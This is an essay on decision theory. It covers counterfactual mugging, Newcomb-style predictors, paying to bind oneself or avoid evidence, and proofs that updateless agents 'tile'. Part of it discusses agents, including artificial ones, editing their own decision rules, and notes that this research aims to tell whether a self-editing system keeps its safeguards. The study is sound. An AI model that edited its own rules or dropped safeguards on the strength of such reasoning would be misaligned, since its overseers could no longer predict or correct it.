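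This is Sleeping Beauty again, because you face the choice once on heads and twice on tails. A halfer's credence that she is the simulation is 1/4, and a thirder's is 1/3. One-boxing gains $1,000,000 if you are the simulation and loses $1,000 if you aren't, so CDT favours it by

Halfing: 1/4 × 1,000,000 − 3/4 × 1,000 = $249,250

Thirding: 1/3 × 1,000,000 − 2/3 × 1,000 = $332,667

Halfing and thirding both recommend one-boxing against an accurate predictor, but only thirding gives the right answer at every level of accuracy. Let t be the chance that the predictor runs a simulation. One-boxing is the better policy when t × 1,000,000 exceeds 1,000, which requires an accuracy above 50.05%. A thirder's credences in being inside and outside the simulation are in the ratio t to 1, so she switches to one-boxing at the same point. A halfer's are in the ratio t/2 to 1 − t/2, so she takes both boxes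 until the accuracy reaches about 50.1%. The gap is small here, but in general only thirding weights each situation by how often the agent would be in it.

### How far the construction extends

Cooper and colleagues ask whether every Newcomb-like problem has an equivalent version with simulations. They represent each thing that varies with the agent's policy, such as a prediction or a twin's choice, as a function from her policy to a response. If sampling her acts a fixed number of times and reacting to the sample could produce that response, they replace it with that many simulations and apply thirding.

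In their example, Dorothea and her twin Theodora play a prisoner's dilemma. Theodora wakes twice and chooses each time, with no memory of the first waking during the second, and she counts as cooperating only if she cooperates both times. Dorothea gets 3 if both twins cooperate, 2 if both defect, 5 if she alone defects and 0 if she alone cooperates. At each waking, Theodora's chance of cooperating varies with Dorothea's as if Theodora ran three simulations of Dorothea, followed the majority with probability 5/6 and did the opposite otherwise. Over two wakings there are six simulations and one real Dorothea, so Dorothea assigns credence 1/7 to being the real one.

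CDT then permits her best policy, which is to cooperate with a probability of about 0.88, for an average payoff of 2.19. But it also permits always defecting, which averages 2.08, and cooperating with a probability of about 0.36, which averages only 1.68, the lowest of any policy. CDT permits this last policy because it requires only that no other act would be better if she expected to follow the policy everywhere else. An updateless agent compares whole policies, so it would never choose the worst one.

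Some responses to your probability of one-boxing can't be produced by running simulations of you. Suppose a machine always lights up if you one-box with probability 1/2, and never does if you are certain to one-box or certain to two-box. If it relied on simulations, they might all two-box even when the probability was 1/2. The results would then be the same as if you were certain to two-box, so the machine would have to stay dark, which means it could not always light up when the probability was 1/2.

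Cooper and colleagues avoid this with "generalised generalised thirding", which needs no simulations. The agent's credence that she is a given part of her environment depends on how often that part acts and how strongly it responds to small changes in her policy. They prove that if every response changes smoothly with the policy, a policy passes CDT's test exactly when no slight shift towards any act would raise its ex ante value. The policy with the highest ex ante value always meets this condition.

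They also show that the method cannot work for every problem. Suppose a demon poisons your wine if it predicts any chance that you will drink it. Safe wine is worth 1 to you, no wine 0 and poisoned wine −100, so the best policy is never to drink. But if you expect to follow that policy, you believe the wine is safe. If you are the real person, you would gain 1 by drinking. If you are the demon's prediction, nothing you do matters, because the real person won't drink. CDT therefore recommends drinking. To avoid this, you would have to be certain that you are not the real person, or give some credence to a situation that can't arise under your policy, such as having poisoned wine in front of you.

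The demon's response jumps from no poison to certain poison as soon as there is any chance that you will drink. If it instead ran one simulation and poisoned the wine if the simulation drank, the best policy would be to drink with probability 1/202, and that policy would be consistent with CDT with thirding.

The method also requires the agent and her simulations to randomise independently. Cooper and colleagues describe a predictor that runs one simulation of you, puts $3 in whichever of two boxes the simulation doesn't take, and charges you $1 to take a box. If the simulation takes neither, the $3 goes into one of them at random. If you choose a box by tossing a coin, and the simulation's coin is independent of yours, you find the money half the time and make 50 cents on average. If the simulation's coin always lands the same way as yours, you never find the money, so the best policy is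 to take neither box. But if you expect to take neither, each box is worth $1.50 on average and costs $1, so CDT recommends taking one.

### Paying Omega

Counterfactual mugging fits the construction easily. Suppose that when the coin lands heads, Omega runs a simulation of you, tells it that the coin landed tails and asks it for $100. When you hear the request, you may be the real person after tails or the simulation after heads, and thirding makes these equally likely. Your payment then costs $100 in one case and causes Omega to hand over $10,000 in the other, so under CDT

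Paying = 0.5 × (−100) + 0.5 × 10,000 = $4,950

This is also the value of the policy before the toss. A similar argument applies to glass boxes. If a perfect predictor simulates how someone would respond to a full box, a person who would take both boxes sees a full one only if she is the simulation. She can then cause the real box to be full by leaving the $1,000 behind.

With more than one simulation, paying can be rational under CDT even when the policy loses money. Suppose Omega asks for $101 on tails, and on heads runs two simulations and pays $100 only if both pay. A policy of paying loses 50 cents per game on average. But a thirder who expects to pay is 2/3 confident that she is one of the simulations and thinks the other will pay, so her own payment seems to decide whether the real person gets $100. Her expected gain from paying is 2/3 × 100 − 1/3 × 101 = $33, which makes paying rational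 under CDT. Refusing is also rational under CDT if she expects to refuse, and the theory gives her no way to choose between the two.

As in Newcomb's problem, the simulation must also care about the real person's money. With Nesov's payoffs, it must value a dollar for the real person at more than one cent of its own. This requirement is weak, and it disappears if the agent's goal doesn't refer to herself. For example, someone who wants the money for a hospital has the same goal whether she is real or simulated. An updateless agent who pays needs a more unusual concern, because she gives up money for the sake of a branch she knows did not happen.

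But the simulation argument works only if she doesn't know that the real coin landed tails. The simulation hears "tails" although the real coin landed heads. Nesov's Omega never lies, so perhaps the word refers to a simulated coin, but then hearing it doesn't tell her how the real coin landed. If she learned that the real coin had landed tails, CDT would again recommend refusing, while an updateless rule would still recommend paying. The simulation argument therefore gives a reason to pay in a problem much like Nesov's, but not in the one he posed.

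### Predictors that simulate nobody

Parfit's driver only has to notice a blush to make a prediction, and a lender may look only at a credit record. Neither runs a copy of anyone's thoughts, so the argument doesn't seem to apply to most real predictors.

An agent who isn't sure how a predictor works can have reason to take only the second box in Newcomb's problem without thinking it is likely to be in a simulation. A chance of just over 0.1% is enough, but this threshold depends on the sums of money. If the second box could hold only $10,000, the chance would have to exceed 10%. A hitchhiker who knows that his driver is an ordinary person has no reason to suspect a simulation.

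Cooper and colleagues suggest that an agent might identify with a prediction even when it isn't a simulation. Perhaps whether she could be some entity should depend only on how it behaves, so that anything certain to act as she does counts as a copy of her. This is hard to accept when the prediction is a tick on a piece of paper. An agent can sensibly wonder whether she is a simulation, because if she were one, there would still be someone wondering. She couldn't find out that she was a tick, because a tick can't wonder or find out anything.

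The credences also look more like tools for calculation than beliefs. In a second version of the twins' problem, which no finite number of simulations reproduces exactly, Cooper and colleagues work out two sets of credences. One makes Dorothea 1/3 confident that she is herself and the other 1/6, and the story gives no reason to prefer either figure. Both sets support cooperating, because differences in the assumed effects of her act compensate for the difference in confidence.

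She also cannot limit the people she might be to those who see what she sees. Cooper and colleagues point out that if twins wear shoes of different colours, and each gives credence only to being someone with shoes like her own, CDT can miss the best policy. Each twin therefore has to give some credence to being the other twin, even though she can see the colour of her own shoes.

A causal theorist has a further reason to hesitate, because Cooper and colleagues calculate the ex ante value of a policy by conditioning on it, as EDT does. They therefore count one-boxing as the best policy even if the prediction was based on the agent's DNA at birth. The same calculation can favour abstaining in the smoking lesion problem, as updateless EDT can. A smoker following the construction would then give some credence to being whatever in her body responds to the lesion, and would abstain to prevent cancer.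 FDT avoids this result. Under FDT, the agent's decision determines both her act and the prediction, whereas in the simulation argument she controls one or the other and doesn't know which.

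## Binding oneself, avoiding evidence and rewriting one's own rule

If an agent follows EDT or CDT, has no reason to think she is a simulation, and hears about Omega's game before the toss, she knows that she will refuse to pay on tails and that Omega will foresee this. She can then look for a way to bind herself to paying. The most she would spend on this is the amount she expects her decision rule to cost her.

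### The price of a binding

The game is worth $0 to her if she stays free to refuse, and $4,950 if something forces her to pay on tails. A fee of F, due whichever way the coin lands, would reduce the second value to $4,950 − F, so before the toss she would pay up to $4,950 to be bound.

Nesov's contract with a third party would work even if the forfeit for refusing Omega were only $101, because the agent would rather pay Omega $100 than owe the forfeit. But after tails she would also pay up to $100 to get out of the contract. If the third party would release her for $50, Omega will foresee that she would buy her release and then refuse to pay, so the contract is useless.

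The next table gives the highest price for a binding in four of the earlier problems.

| Problem | Who would pay | What the binding makes her do | Highest price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual mugging | Followers of EDT or CDT | Pay on tails | $4,950 |
| Parfit's hitchhiker, 99% accuracy | Followers of EDT or CDT | Pay on arrival | $979,010 |
| Newcomb's opaque boxes, 99% accuracy | Followers of CDT | Take one box | $979,000 |
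| XOR blackmail, one house in ten infested | Followers of EDT | Refuse to pay | $900 |

The last price is low only because the blackmailer asks for little. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein 2015) describes an artificial agent that trades shares and sees a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. A researcher sends it a letter on the same terms as the termite letter, but asks for $100 million. A policy of paying costs $100.2 million on average, compared with $0.6 million for a policy of refusing. An evidential agent would therefore give up to $99.6 million in advance for a device that stopped it from paying the researcher.

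These prices also depend on when the agent buys. Suppose Omega examined her last week but has not yet tossed the coin. A CDT agent now offers nothing, because binding herself can't change what Omega found and would cost her $50 on average. An EDT agent still offers $4,950, because binding herself is evidence that Omega expected her to pay. She stops offering only when she hears "tails". Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) note the same difference in Newcomb's problem in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*. A causal agent will pay to commit to taking one box until the predictor has observed her, and an evidential agent facing glass boxes will pay until she has seen what is in them.

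### Paying not to look

An evidential agent has another way to protect herself, which is to stay ignorant. In ordinary decisions this would be foolish. The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free evidence cannot lower the expected utility of an agent who updates on it and then chooses the best act. His proof compares two quantities:

Choosing now = maxₐ Σₒ P(o) × E(U | a, o)

Choosing after looking = Σₒ P(o) × maxₐ E(U | a, o)

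An agent who looks first can fit her act to what she sees instead of choosing one act for every observation, so her expected value is never lower than if she chose now. Without a forecast, the market trader would open her stall, which has an expected value of 0.4 × 20 + 0.6 × 100 = 68. The forecast raises this to 72, so it is worth 4 to her.

Good's proof uses the same P(o) in both lines, which assumes that the chance of each observation doesn't depend on whether the agent looks or what she then does. A predictor can break this assumption. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (Everitt, Leike and Hutter, 2015) describes a variation of Newcomb's problem, called Newcomb with Looking, in which the agent may look inside the second box before choosing. Suppose the predictor forecasts her final choice with 99% accuracy. An evidential agent who doesn't look takes only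 the second box and averages $990,000. If she looks, she takes both boxes whatever she sees, as she does with glass boxes, and averages only $11,000, because the predictor will probably have foreseen this and left the second box empty.

Looking costs her $979,000 in expectation, so she would pay up to that much to keep the box shut, even after its contents are fixed. If the box were 99% likely to be full whether or not she looked, as Good's assumption requires, looking would be worth 0.99 × 1,001,000 + 0.01 × 1,000 = $991,000, which is $1,000 more than not looking. In counterfactual mugging, she would pay up to $4,950 to avoid learning how the coin landed, if Omega would accept her answer without telling her. A causal agent takes both boxes whether or not she looks, so looking is worth nothing to her.

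An updateless agent doesn't need to bind herself or avoid evidence. She can choose the policy "take one box whatever I see", so being able to look can't make her best policy worse, provided the predictor responds only to what she does and not to what she knows. She can still let later acts depend on later information when her prior favours this. *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* mentions one reason her prior might not, which is that other agents could exploit the dependence.

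### What a causal agent would turn herself into

Contracts and nailed lids deal with one problem at a time. An agent who could edit her own decision rule could prepare for all of them at once. Soares and Fallenstein show that a causal agent with this power would only partly turn herself into one that handles predictors well.

They imagine a causal agent that will play a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself. Each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. There are four steps:

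1. The agent may edit its decision rule.
2. Someone copies it.
3. The agent and the copy may each edit their own rules.
4. They play.

At step 1, an edit that makes the agent cooperate will pass to the copy, so it raises the agent's payoff from 1 to 2, and CDT recommends it. At step 3, the same edit would change only one of the players. Whatever the other does, the agent gets 1 less by cooperating than by defecting, so CDT recommends leaving the rule alone. The agent's preferences are the same at both steps, and it has learned nothing unexpected.

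Soares and Fallenstein conclude that a causal agent able to edit itself at time t would adopt the rule of always choosing the behaviour that would have had the best effects if the agent had fixed it at t. The edited agent one-boxes only if the prediction is causally downstream of the edit. Suppose a woman edits herself this way on Monday and later that week meets two predictors, each 99% accurate.

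| When the predictor scanned her | What she does | Average winnings |
|---|---|---|
| Sunday | Takes both boxes | $11,000 |
| Tuesday | Takes one box | $990,000 |

The date that matters is when the predictor's information was taken from the agent, not when the predictor makes its forecast. In Retro Blackmail, a researcher has an old copy of an artificial agent's source code. He can release a virus that will cost him and the agent $150 million each unless the agent pays him $100 million. He will release it only if he is confident that the agent will pay. The agent can edit its own code before he decides. An edit that made it refuse to pay would protect it, because he would see from the old code that the agent was going to make this edit.

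But a causal agent reasons that the edit can't affect what he reads in the old code. If he is going to release the virus anyway, an agent that can still pay loses $100 million and one that can't loses $150 million, so the causal agent declines the edit. If it is certain that the virus is coming, it would even pay $49 million to stop someone else from making the edit.

A causal theorist can accept all of this. By her standards, the successor gives up nothing the edit could have caused, and an agent that regrets its old code regrets something outside its control. So the argument doesn't refute CDT on its own terms, but it does remove one excuse for building or becoming a causal agent, namely that she would correct the fault herself once she was clever enough. It also shows that when CDT recommends abandoning CDT, as critics often say it does, it doesn't recommend any updateless rule. Soares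 and Fallenstein add that EDT is unstable for similar reasons. An evidential agent who has already seen a full glass box has no reason to edit herself into someone who would leave the $1,000 behind.

### Selling boxes to a causal agent

In Newcomb's problem, a causal agent wins less than she could have, but she doesn't lose any of her own money. Oesterheld and Conitzer construct a case where she does. A seller offers two boxes at $1 each, and the buyer may buy one or neither. Yesterday the seller put $3 in each box she predicted the buyer would not buy. The seller's predictions are 75% accurate, and the buyer knows all this.

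A box that the buyer takes holds $3 with a probability of only 25%, so buying one is worth 0.25 × 3 − 1 = −$0.25. An evidential agent keeps her dollar. A causal agent uses her probabilities for what the seller predicted, without conditioning on her own choice. Let p₀, p₁ and p₂ be her probabilities that the seller predicted no purchase, box 1 and box 2. Then

P(box 1 holds $3) = p₀ + p₂

P(box 2 holds $3) = p₀ + p₁

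These add up to 1 + p₀, so at least one is 1/2 or more. The corresponding box seems to be worth at least $1.50, so CDT recommends buying it for $1.

It is easy to miss why a causal agent values a box at $1.50 rather than 75 cents. In the forum exchange *How does this allow extracting money from CDTheorists?*, a reader calculated that the buyer should expect to lose and asked why a causal agent would buy. The reply was that 75 cents is the expected content of a box given that she takes it, and a causal agent doesn't condition on taking it. Once she has paid, she does update on her purchase and agrees with the seller that the box is probably empty.

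A second version turns the expected loss into a certain one. The seller made her prediction on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday, the seller offers to cancel Tuesday's sale for 20 cents. The buyer can't commit on Monday to buying nothing on Tuesday. She foresees that she will buy a box and expects to lose 25 cents on it, so she pays 20 cents to cancel. She could have kept all her money by declining both offers.

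An evidential agent who expected to follow CDT on Tuesday would also pay the 20 cents to bind herself. When the offer is made on Monday, CDT itself values the coming purchase at −$0.25. This answers an objection causal theorists sometimes make, that the "expected loss" is a loss only by EDT's way of calculating, which they reject. By Tuesday the buyer values the same purchase at +$0.50 or more, although she has learned nothing new about the boxes.

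### Replies for the causal theorist

The seller doesn't need to be right 75% of the time, which weakens the objection that nobody could predict a careful causal agent well enough. If she is right 55% of the time, she can put $2.10 in the boxes instead of $3. The causal agent then thinks one box is worth at least $1.05, but the box the agent takes holds 0.45 × $2.10 = 94.5 cents on average. People are often at least this predictable. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention a program that had played about 2.2 million rounds of rock-paper-scissors online and won 61% more rounds than it lost.

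The buyer could make herself unpredictable by tossing a coin to choose a box. If the seller has filled one box, a random choice has an expected value of 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50. But CDT gives her no reason to prefer tossing, because its expected value is never higher than that of the better box. She is willing to toss only when she thinks the boxes are equally good. If the seller would empty both boxes on seeing her take out a coin, tossing it causes a loss, so she goes back to choosing deliberately.

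Yudkowsky and Soares make the same point with Death in Damascus. Once the traveller's confidence that he will stay settles at 50.05%, staying and fleeing both score 499.5. Someone then offers to sell him, for $1, a coin whose toss Death cannot predict. He refuses, because deciding by the coin scores the same 499.5, less the dollar. But Death predicts his deliberate choices perfectly, so the coin would have raised his chance of survival from zero to one half.

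The causal theorist may instead say that the boxes are irrelevant because CDT was never meant for sellers who can predict buyers' choices. That is hard to maintain, because Newcomb's problem has the same sort of predictor and is supposed to show CDT's merits.

A better defence is that we can't expect agents in general to agree with themselves across time. CDT approves of binding oneself to one box before the scan and of taking both afterwards, and EDT does much the same when the boxes are glass, yet few people think this refutes either theory. Oesterheld and Conitzer answer that in those cases the predictor looks at the causal agent, or the evidential agent looks into the box, between the two choices, whereas nothing like that happens between Monday and Tuesday. Schwarz's defence of CDT in the insurance case still applies, since the buyer on Monday can treat Tuesday's buyer as another person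 whom she doesn't control. But that defence is more expensive here, because the two buyers hand over money that neither had to risk.

The theory could also change. Oesterheld and Conitzer consider three amendments:

- *Ratification.* No option here still looks best once the buyer has decided on it. If she expects to take box 1, box 2 looks better, and if she expects to buy nothing, both boxes look full. An unpredictable coin would pass, but the seller can defeat it by leaving both boxes empty whenever she predicts that the buyer will toss one.
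- *Following the policy one would have committed to before the first decision.* The buyer then declines the Monday offer, because buying nothing on either day is better. The rule doesn't help if there is only the Tuesday offer. It also makes advice depend on trivial earlier choices. Suppose someone decides on Thursday whether to eat a peppermint, a predictor scans her on Friday and she faces Newcomb's boxes on Saturday. With the peppermint, her first decision comes before the scan and she should take one box. Without it she should take both.
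- *Using several probability distributions and judging each option by its worst case.* Each box is probably empty under one of the distributions, so the buyer declines both. In Newcomb's problem she still takes both boxes, because that is $1,000 better under every distribution.

The last amendment keeps the dominance argument and prevents the loss, so the scheme does not refute two-boxing itself. But the amendment uses the same cautious rule that led the bettor at Ellsberg's urn to abandon her plan, and a causal theorist who adopts that rule gives up ordinary expected utility.

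It is uncertain how much a sure loss proves. Abram Demski, who found a related scheme, wrote that EDT and CDT are both dynamically inconsistent but only CDT is open to this kind of trap, and wondered how special a status such arguments deserve. Evidential agents can be trapped too. Conitzer published a trap for them in 2015, based on Sleeping Beauty, and the researcher with the $100 million letter would take far more than 20 cents from an evidential agent. The researcher's scheme works because the agent updates on the letter, whereas the box seller's scheme requires no new evidence.

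### Rules that leave themselves alone

An agent has reason to bind herself only if she expects to depart from her best plan. If her decision rule always has her carry out that plan, she should have no reason to bind or edit herself. Such a rule is said to tile, meaning that its followers never strictly prefer to change it. In *Seeking Collaborators*, Demski recommends tiling as a test of decision rules because it eliminates most of the existing ones. CDT fails the test in Newcomb's problem, and EDT fails it when the boxes are glass.

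The test is not sufficient, however. The causal agent's chosen successor seems to pass it, because her standard stays fixed at time t and gives her no reason to edit herself again. But she still pays anyone who holds a copy of her old code.

Demski and colleagues set out to prove that updateless rules tile. Their interest comes from AI safety, where researchers want to know whether a system that can edit itself would keep its safeguards. Earlier work concerned agents that act only on what they can prove, and Löb's theorem was an obstacle there, as it was in the problem with the $5 bill. Stuart Armstrong had observed that this obstacle disappears for agents that reason with probabilities. Demski and colleagues offer three main theorems for such agents and describe them as mathematical sketches.

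They treat an edit as a special kind of act, which forces particular responses to particular other observations. Every edit has a lookalike, an ordinary act that an outsider couldn't tell from the edit but that changes nothing, such as pretending to use a soldering iron on one's own circuits. The effective policy of an agent who edits herself is what she would do as seen from outside. One finds it by replacing each edit with its lookalike, writing in the responses that the edit would have forced, and repeating until no edits are left.

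Theorem 1 concerns UDT 1.1, which scores whole policies, and needs one assumption. *Policy Fairness* states that two policies with the same effective policy have the same expected utility. It rules out a world that rewards or punishes agents for their programming language, say, or for editing as such. The proof is short:

1. Take any policy that includes an edit.
2. Its effective policy contains no edits, so it is its own effective policy. The two policies therefore have the same effective policy.
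3. By Policy Fairness, they have the same expected utility.
4. UDT 1.1 compares all policies, including the one without edits, so the policy with the edit can't be strictly better than every alternative.

In counterfactual mugging, suppose the agent may edit herself the evening before the toss.

| The evening before | Response to "tails", before any edit | Effective policy | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
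| Edit herself to pay | Refuse | Pretend to edit, then pay | $4,950 |
| Pretend to edit | Pay | Pretend to edit, then pay | $4,950 |
| Pretend to edit | Refuse | Pretend to edit, then refuse | $0 |

An evidential or causal agent knows that she won't carry out the second row, so she compares the first with the third and will pay up to $4,950 for the edit. An agent who follows UDT 1.1 can carry out the second row, and the most she would pay for the edit is zero. (She might still edit herself if it cost nothing, because the theorem excludes only a strict preference.)

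Demski and colleagues are not satisfied with this. UDT 1.1 chooses every response in one calculation, so the agent never has to trust a later decision that she hasn't already made. They want a result that respects what they call the Vingean principle, which is that an agent should be able to trust a successor whose acts she can't predict in detail.

UDT 1.0, which scores one response at a time, is closer to this. But an agent who uses it can fall into the two-button trap, and if she sees the trap, she has a reason to edit herself. If she again assigns a probability of 0.2 to pressing green at the other request, pressing red at the first request scores $4. Pressing green and forcing herself to press green at the other request too scores $10, so she would pay up to $6 for the edit.

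Theorem 2 excludes such cases with a second assumption, *Policy Coordination*. If some policy is at least as good overall as the one the agent follows, then each of its responses, scored on its own, must also be at least as good as hers. The button case violates this, because pressing green twice is the better policy but green scores only $2 by itself. Now suppose that UDT 1.0 strictly preferred an edit. Policy Fairness implies that the agent's effective policy would be just as good as her actual one. Policy Coordination then implies that the lookalike would score at least as well as the edit, which contradicts the supposition.

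The objection to this theorem is that it assumes most of what it is meant to prove. The agent trusts her later decisions because the theorem assumes that her decisions fit together well, not because of anything she knows about how she makes them.

### Trusting a decision one can't foresee

In Theorem 3, the agent follows UDT 1.0 and reasons about her own rule without knowing what it will tell her to do. It has five assumptions:

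- *Limited Self-Modification.* An edit forces exactly one response, to a different observation, and the forced response is not another edit.
- *Fine-Grained Fairness.* An edit scores the same as its lookalike on the supposition that she already responds as the edit would make her respond.
- *Knowledge of Decision Procedure.* She is certain that her response to each observation will be whatever UDT 1.0 recommends, though she may not know what that is.
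- *Action Coordination.* She is certain that the response which scores best by itself at a second observation also belongs to the best pair of responses to the first and second observations.
- *Faith in Joint Argmax.* Suppose she learns only that her second response will be the one in the best pair, whichever that is. With the best first response to go with it, she must expect at least as much as she would from the best pair itself.

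The proof shows that no edit scores higher than the best ordinary act. By Fine-Grained Fairness, an edit is worth the same as a pair of responses, its lookalike now and the forced response later, so it is worth no more than the best such pair. By Faith in Joint Argmax, the best pair is worth no more than a good first response together with the statement "my second response will be the one in the best pair". By Action Coordination, this statement can be replaced with "my second response will be the one that scores best by itself". By Knowledge of Decision Procedure, she is already certain of that, so supposing it doesn't change the score of the first response, which is an ordinary act.

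This result respects, or nearly respects, the Vingean principle. Demski and colleagues think Faith in Joint Argmax is too strong because it requires the agent to know how good her later choice will be before she knows what she will choose. They compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be without knowing the move.

The assumption excludes even everyday doubt about what one will later calculate. Suppose an updateless agent has worked out today that pressing green tomorrow will earn her $10 and pressing red will earn nothing. She knows that tomorrow she will press whichever button her calculation rates higher, but she is only 80% sure that it will be green. Leaving the decision until tomorrow is then worth $8 to her, and an edit that forces green is worth $10, so she would pay up to $2 to bind herself.

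An appendix proves a variant with a simpler form of faith, but the variant assumes that learning one response never changes which response is best elsewhere. That assumption fails whenever two responses have to match. Demski and colleagues also admit that the limits on editing are severe. They expect to relax these limits, though not completely, because a learning agent can never finish observing the effects of a permanent change to herself.

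### Reasons to prefer another successor

The fairness assumptions exclude more than worlds set up to punish the agent. On Demski and colleagues' evidential reading of UDT, a policy's score depends on what choosing it would be evidence for, as well as on what it would cause. Two policies with the same effective behaviour can therefore score differently, because choosing one gives the agent different evidence from choosing the other.

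Suppose the smoking lesion influences which policy people arrive at by ordinary deliberation. With the earlier numbers, a policy of smoking scores −30 and a policy of abstaining scores −10. Suppose also that people who edit themselves into smokers have the lesion no more often than abstainers do. Editing oneself to smoke then scores 10 − 10 = 0, so an updateless evidential agent strictly prefers it. Nobody punishes her for how she thinks, and Policy Fairness fails only because people who become smokers by deliberation have the lesion more often than people who become smokers by editing themselves.

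An edit that the agent almost never makes could also carry misleading news, as taking the $1 bill did. In Soares and Fallenstein's example, an agent would take a certain act only if cosmic rays had damaged the agent, so supposing that it takes the act suggests that it needs repair. Readers who think choices should be scored by their effects or by logical dependence will see this as a fault in evidential scoring. Whether or not it is one, the theorems' guarantee that updateless agents approve of themselves covers only problems in which editing is no better as news than pretending to edit.

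Demski's *Understanding Trust Project Update*, from January 2026, describes a second paper, *Communication & Trust*, which weakens some of the earlier assumptions. The first paper treated edits as a separate class of acts that always work, while the second gives every act some chance of disrupting the agent's reasoning. He calls it an incremental improvement.

A bolder attempt is *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, an unsigned, undated web manuscript with no sign of peer review. It lets Faith in Joint Argmax fail by some amount ε and traces the error through the proof of Theorem 3. The proof uses the assumption only once, so it is easy to check that the error doesn't grow. An edit can therefore look better than the best ordinary act by at most ε.

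The manuscript then argues that an agent who repeatedly faces the same kind of problem will learn what her options are worth, and that her average error will shrink towards zero. This argument needs further conditions. One version requires the probabilities of her responses in different branches to be independent, and another requires her to keep trying every ordinary option indefinitely, though less and less often. The argument also still requires each edit to force only one response.

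Even if the argument is right, the average error can shrink to zero while the agent still makes occasional large errors, as long as they become rare enough. If she can edit herself permanently, one such error is enough to do lasting damage. The result also doesn't cover a problem she meets only once, such as Omega's.

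## Whether a plan never actually made can bind

Suppose Omega's coin has landed tails, and Omega asks each of three women for $100. Ann heard about the game before the toss and signed a contract that costs her $1,000 if she refuses. Beth also heard about it before the toss and resolved to pay, but nothing stops her from changing her mind. Carol had never heard of Omega, but would have resolved to pay if she had thought about such games beforehand. An updateless rule recommends paying in all three cases, because each woman's prior favoured the policy of paying.

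Under EDT and CDT, Ann should pay too, since $100 is less than $1,000. Some people may also be able to bind themselves without a contract. In *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, Schwarz describes such a person as a kind of automaton who later carries out her plan without deciding anything. He is somewhat sympathetic to the view that a perfectly rational agent needs this ability, but he denies that anyone who is still free to choose can rationally decide to take one box.

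The theories disagree about Beth and Carol:

| | Ann, bound | Beth, resolved but free | Carol, never warned |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDT and CDT | Pay | Refuse | Refuse |
| McClennen's resolute choice | Pay | Pay | Refuse |
| UDT and Meacham's cohesive decision theory | Pay | Pay | Pay |

McClennen gives weight only to resolutions that the agent actually made. Under Christopher Meacham's 2010 theory, she should follow the strategy she would have chosen with her initial probabilities, whether or not she ever considered it. Greene (2018) explains in *Success-First Decision Theories* that Gauthier, who defended drinking the toxin, later took a narrower view than McClennen's, on which an agent should follow a plan only if doing so leaves her better off than if she had never committed to it. A hitchhiker who resolved in the desert to pay should therefore pay, because without the resolution he would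 have died there. Beth should refuse, because without her resolution she would keep her $100.

Greene objects that McClennen's theory helps only people who know what is coming. In Newcomb's problem, a resolute chooser takes one box if she hears about the boxes before the scan, and both if she hears about them afterwards. It seems arbitrary that what she should do depends on when she heard. But a resolution binds only someone who has made it, and Carol hasn't made one, so if she should pay, the reason can't be that she ought to keep her word.

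### The best disposition and the best act

In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz considers a blackmailer who threatens to ruin you unless you pay her one dollar. FDT recommends refusing, because a good predictor rarely blackmails people who would refuse. Schwarz calls refusing insane, because the blackmailer has already made her demand and you can no longer avoid it. He also admits that neither side can prove its judgement from premises the other accepts.

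MacAskill (2019), in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, appeals to a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs. If you are certain which state you are in and what each act would lead to, you should choose the act with the highest utility. The hitchhiker in the city and Carol after tails both have this certainty, so the principle implies that both should refuse to pay. The argument doesn't depend on whether the problem is fair, because the principle applies however the agent got into her situation.

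Guaranteed Payoffs is a limited form of consequentialism in dynamic choice, so anyone who would pay the driver already rejects it. MacAskill's Bomb example is meant to show the drawback of rejecting it. You are the last person in the universe and must take one of two open boxes. The right-hand box is empty, and taking it costs $100. The left-hand box holds a bomb that will burn you slowly to death if you take that box. A long-dead predictor put the bomb there because she expected you to take the right-hand box, and she would have left it out if she had expected you to take the left. She errs once in a trillion trillion cases. CDT and EDT recommend paying the $100, while FDT recommends taking the left-hand box.

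One of MacAskill's readers noted that the story doesn't specify what the predictor imagined you seeing. If she forecast your response to an empty left-hand box, your response to a bomb makes no difference to her forecast, and an updateless agent pays the $100 too. If she forecast your response to a bomb, the policy of taking the left-hand box anyway saves $100 and carries a 1 in 10²⁴ chance of burning to death. That policy is better unless burning to death is worse for you than losing 10²⁶ dollars. Unlike the hitchhiker, who gives up a little money in almost every case to avoid dying, someone with this policy accepts death in an extremely rare case to save a little money in all the others.

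Intuitions about Bomb may be unreliable, because nobody could be that sure of a predictor. Suppose your prior includes a one-in-a-million chance that she placed bombs by tossing a coin. A policy of taking the bomb then has a one-in-two-million chance of burning you, and it is better than paying the $100 only if burning is no worse than losing $200 million. Most people would therefore pay the $100 even under an updateless rule. However, MacAskill can stipulate that you have no such doubts, and a defender of FDT then has to accept that you should take the bomb and burn.

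Bentham's Bulldog, a philosophy blogger, gives an example without astronomical odds. A predictor puts everyone to sleep and wakes only the people it expects to cut off a leg, painfully, thirty years later. Its forecasts are 99.9% accurate, and being awake is worth far more than a leg. This has the same structure as the hitchhiker case, but almost nobody thinks that a woman who has been awake for thirty years should cut off her leg.

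An exchange in the comments on MacAskill's essay is close to Carol's situation. A commenter considered a selfish person who sees the bomb and might be the predictor's simulation. If she is the simulation, her choice makes no difference to her, and if she is real, taking the bomb kills her. Someone replied that before opening her eyes, she would have wanted to bind herself to taking it. The commenter answered that she could say she had made no such commitment, and that he wasn't sure how to reply to her unless her kind of selfishness was a mistake.

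MacAskill thinks FDT's defenders have mixed up the question of how to judge an act with the question of which decision procedure to follow. In chess, a player wins by giving checkmate, but she plays better by following rules of thumb such as keeping her queen back early on. CDT and EDT are standards for judging acts, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares mostly seem to look for the decision procedure that earns its users the most, and then judge acts by whether they conform to it. He adds that the best procedure depends on the world. If a long-dead predictor had filled some boxes and MacAskill could see what was inside, he would hope that his daughter followed CDT.

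Like Parfit, he thinks that the hitchhiker should become someone who pays but that paying is irrational, and he thinks the same about Carol.

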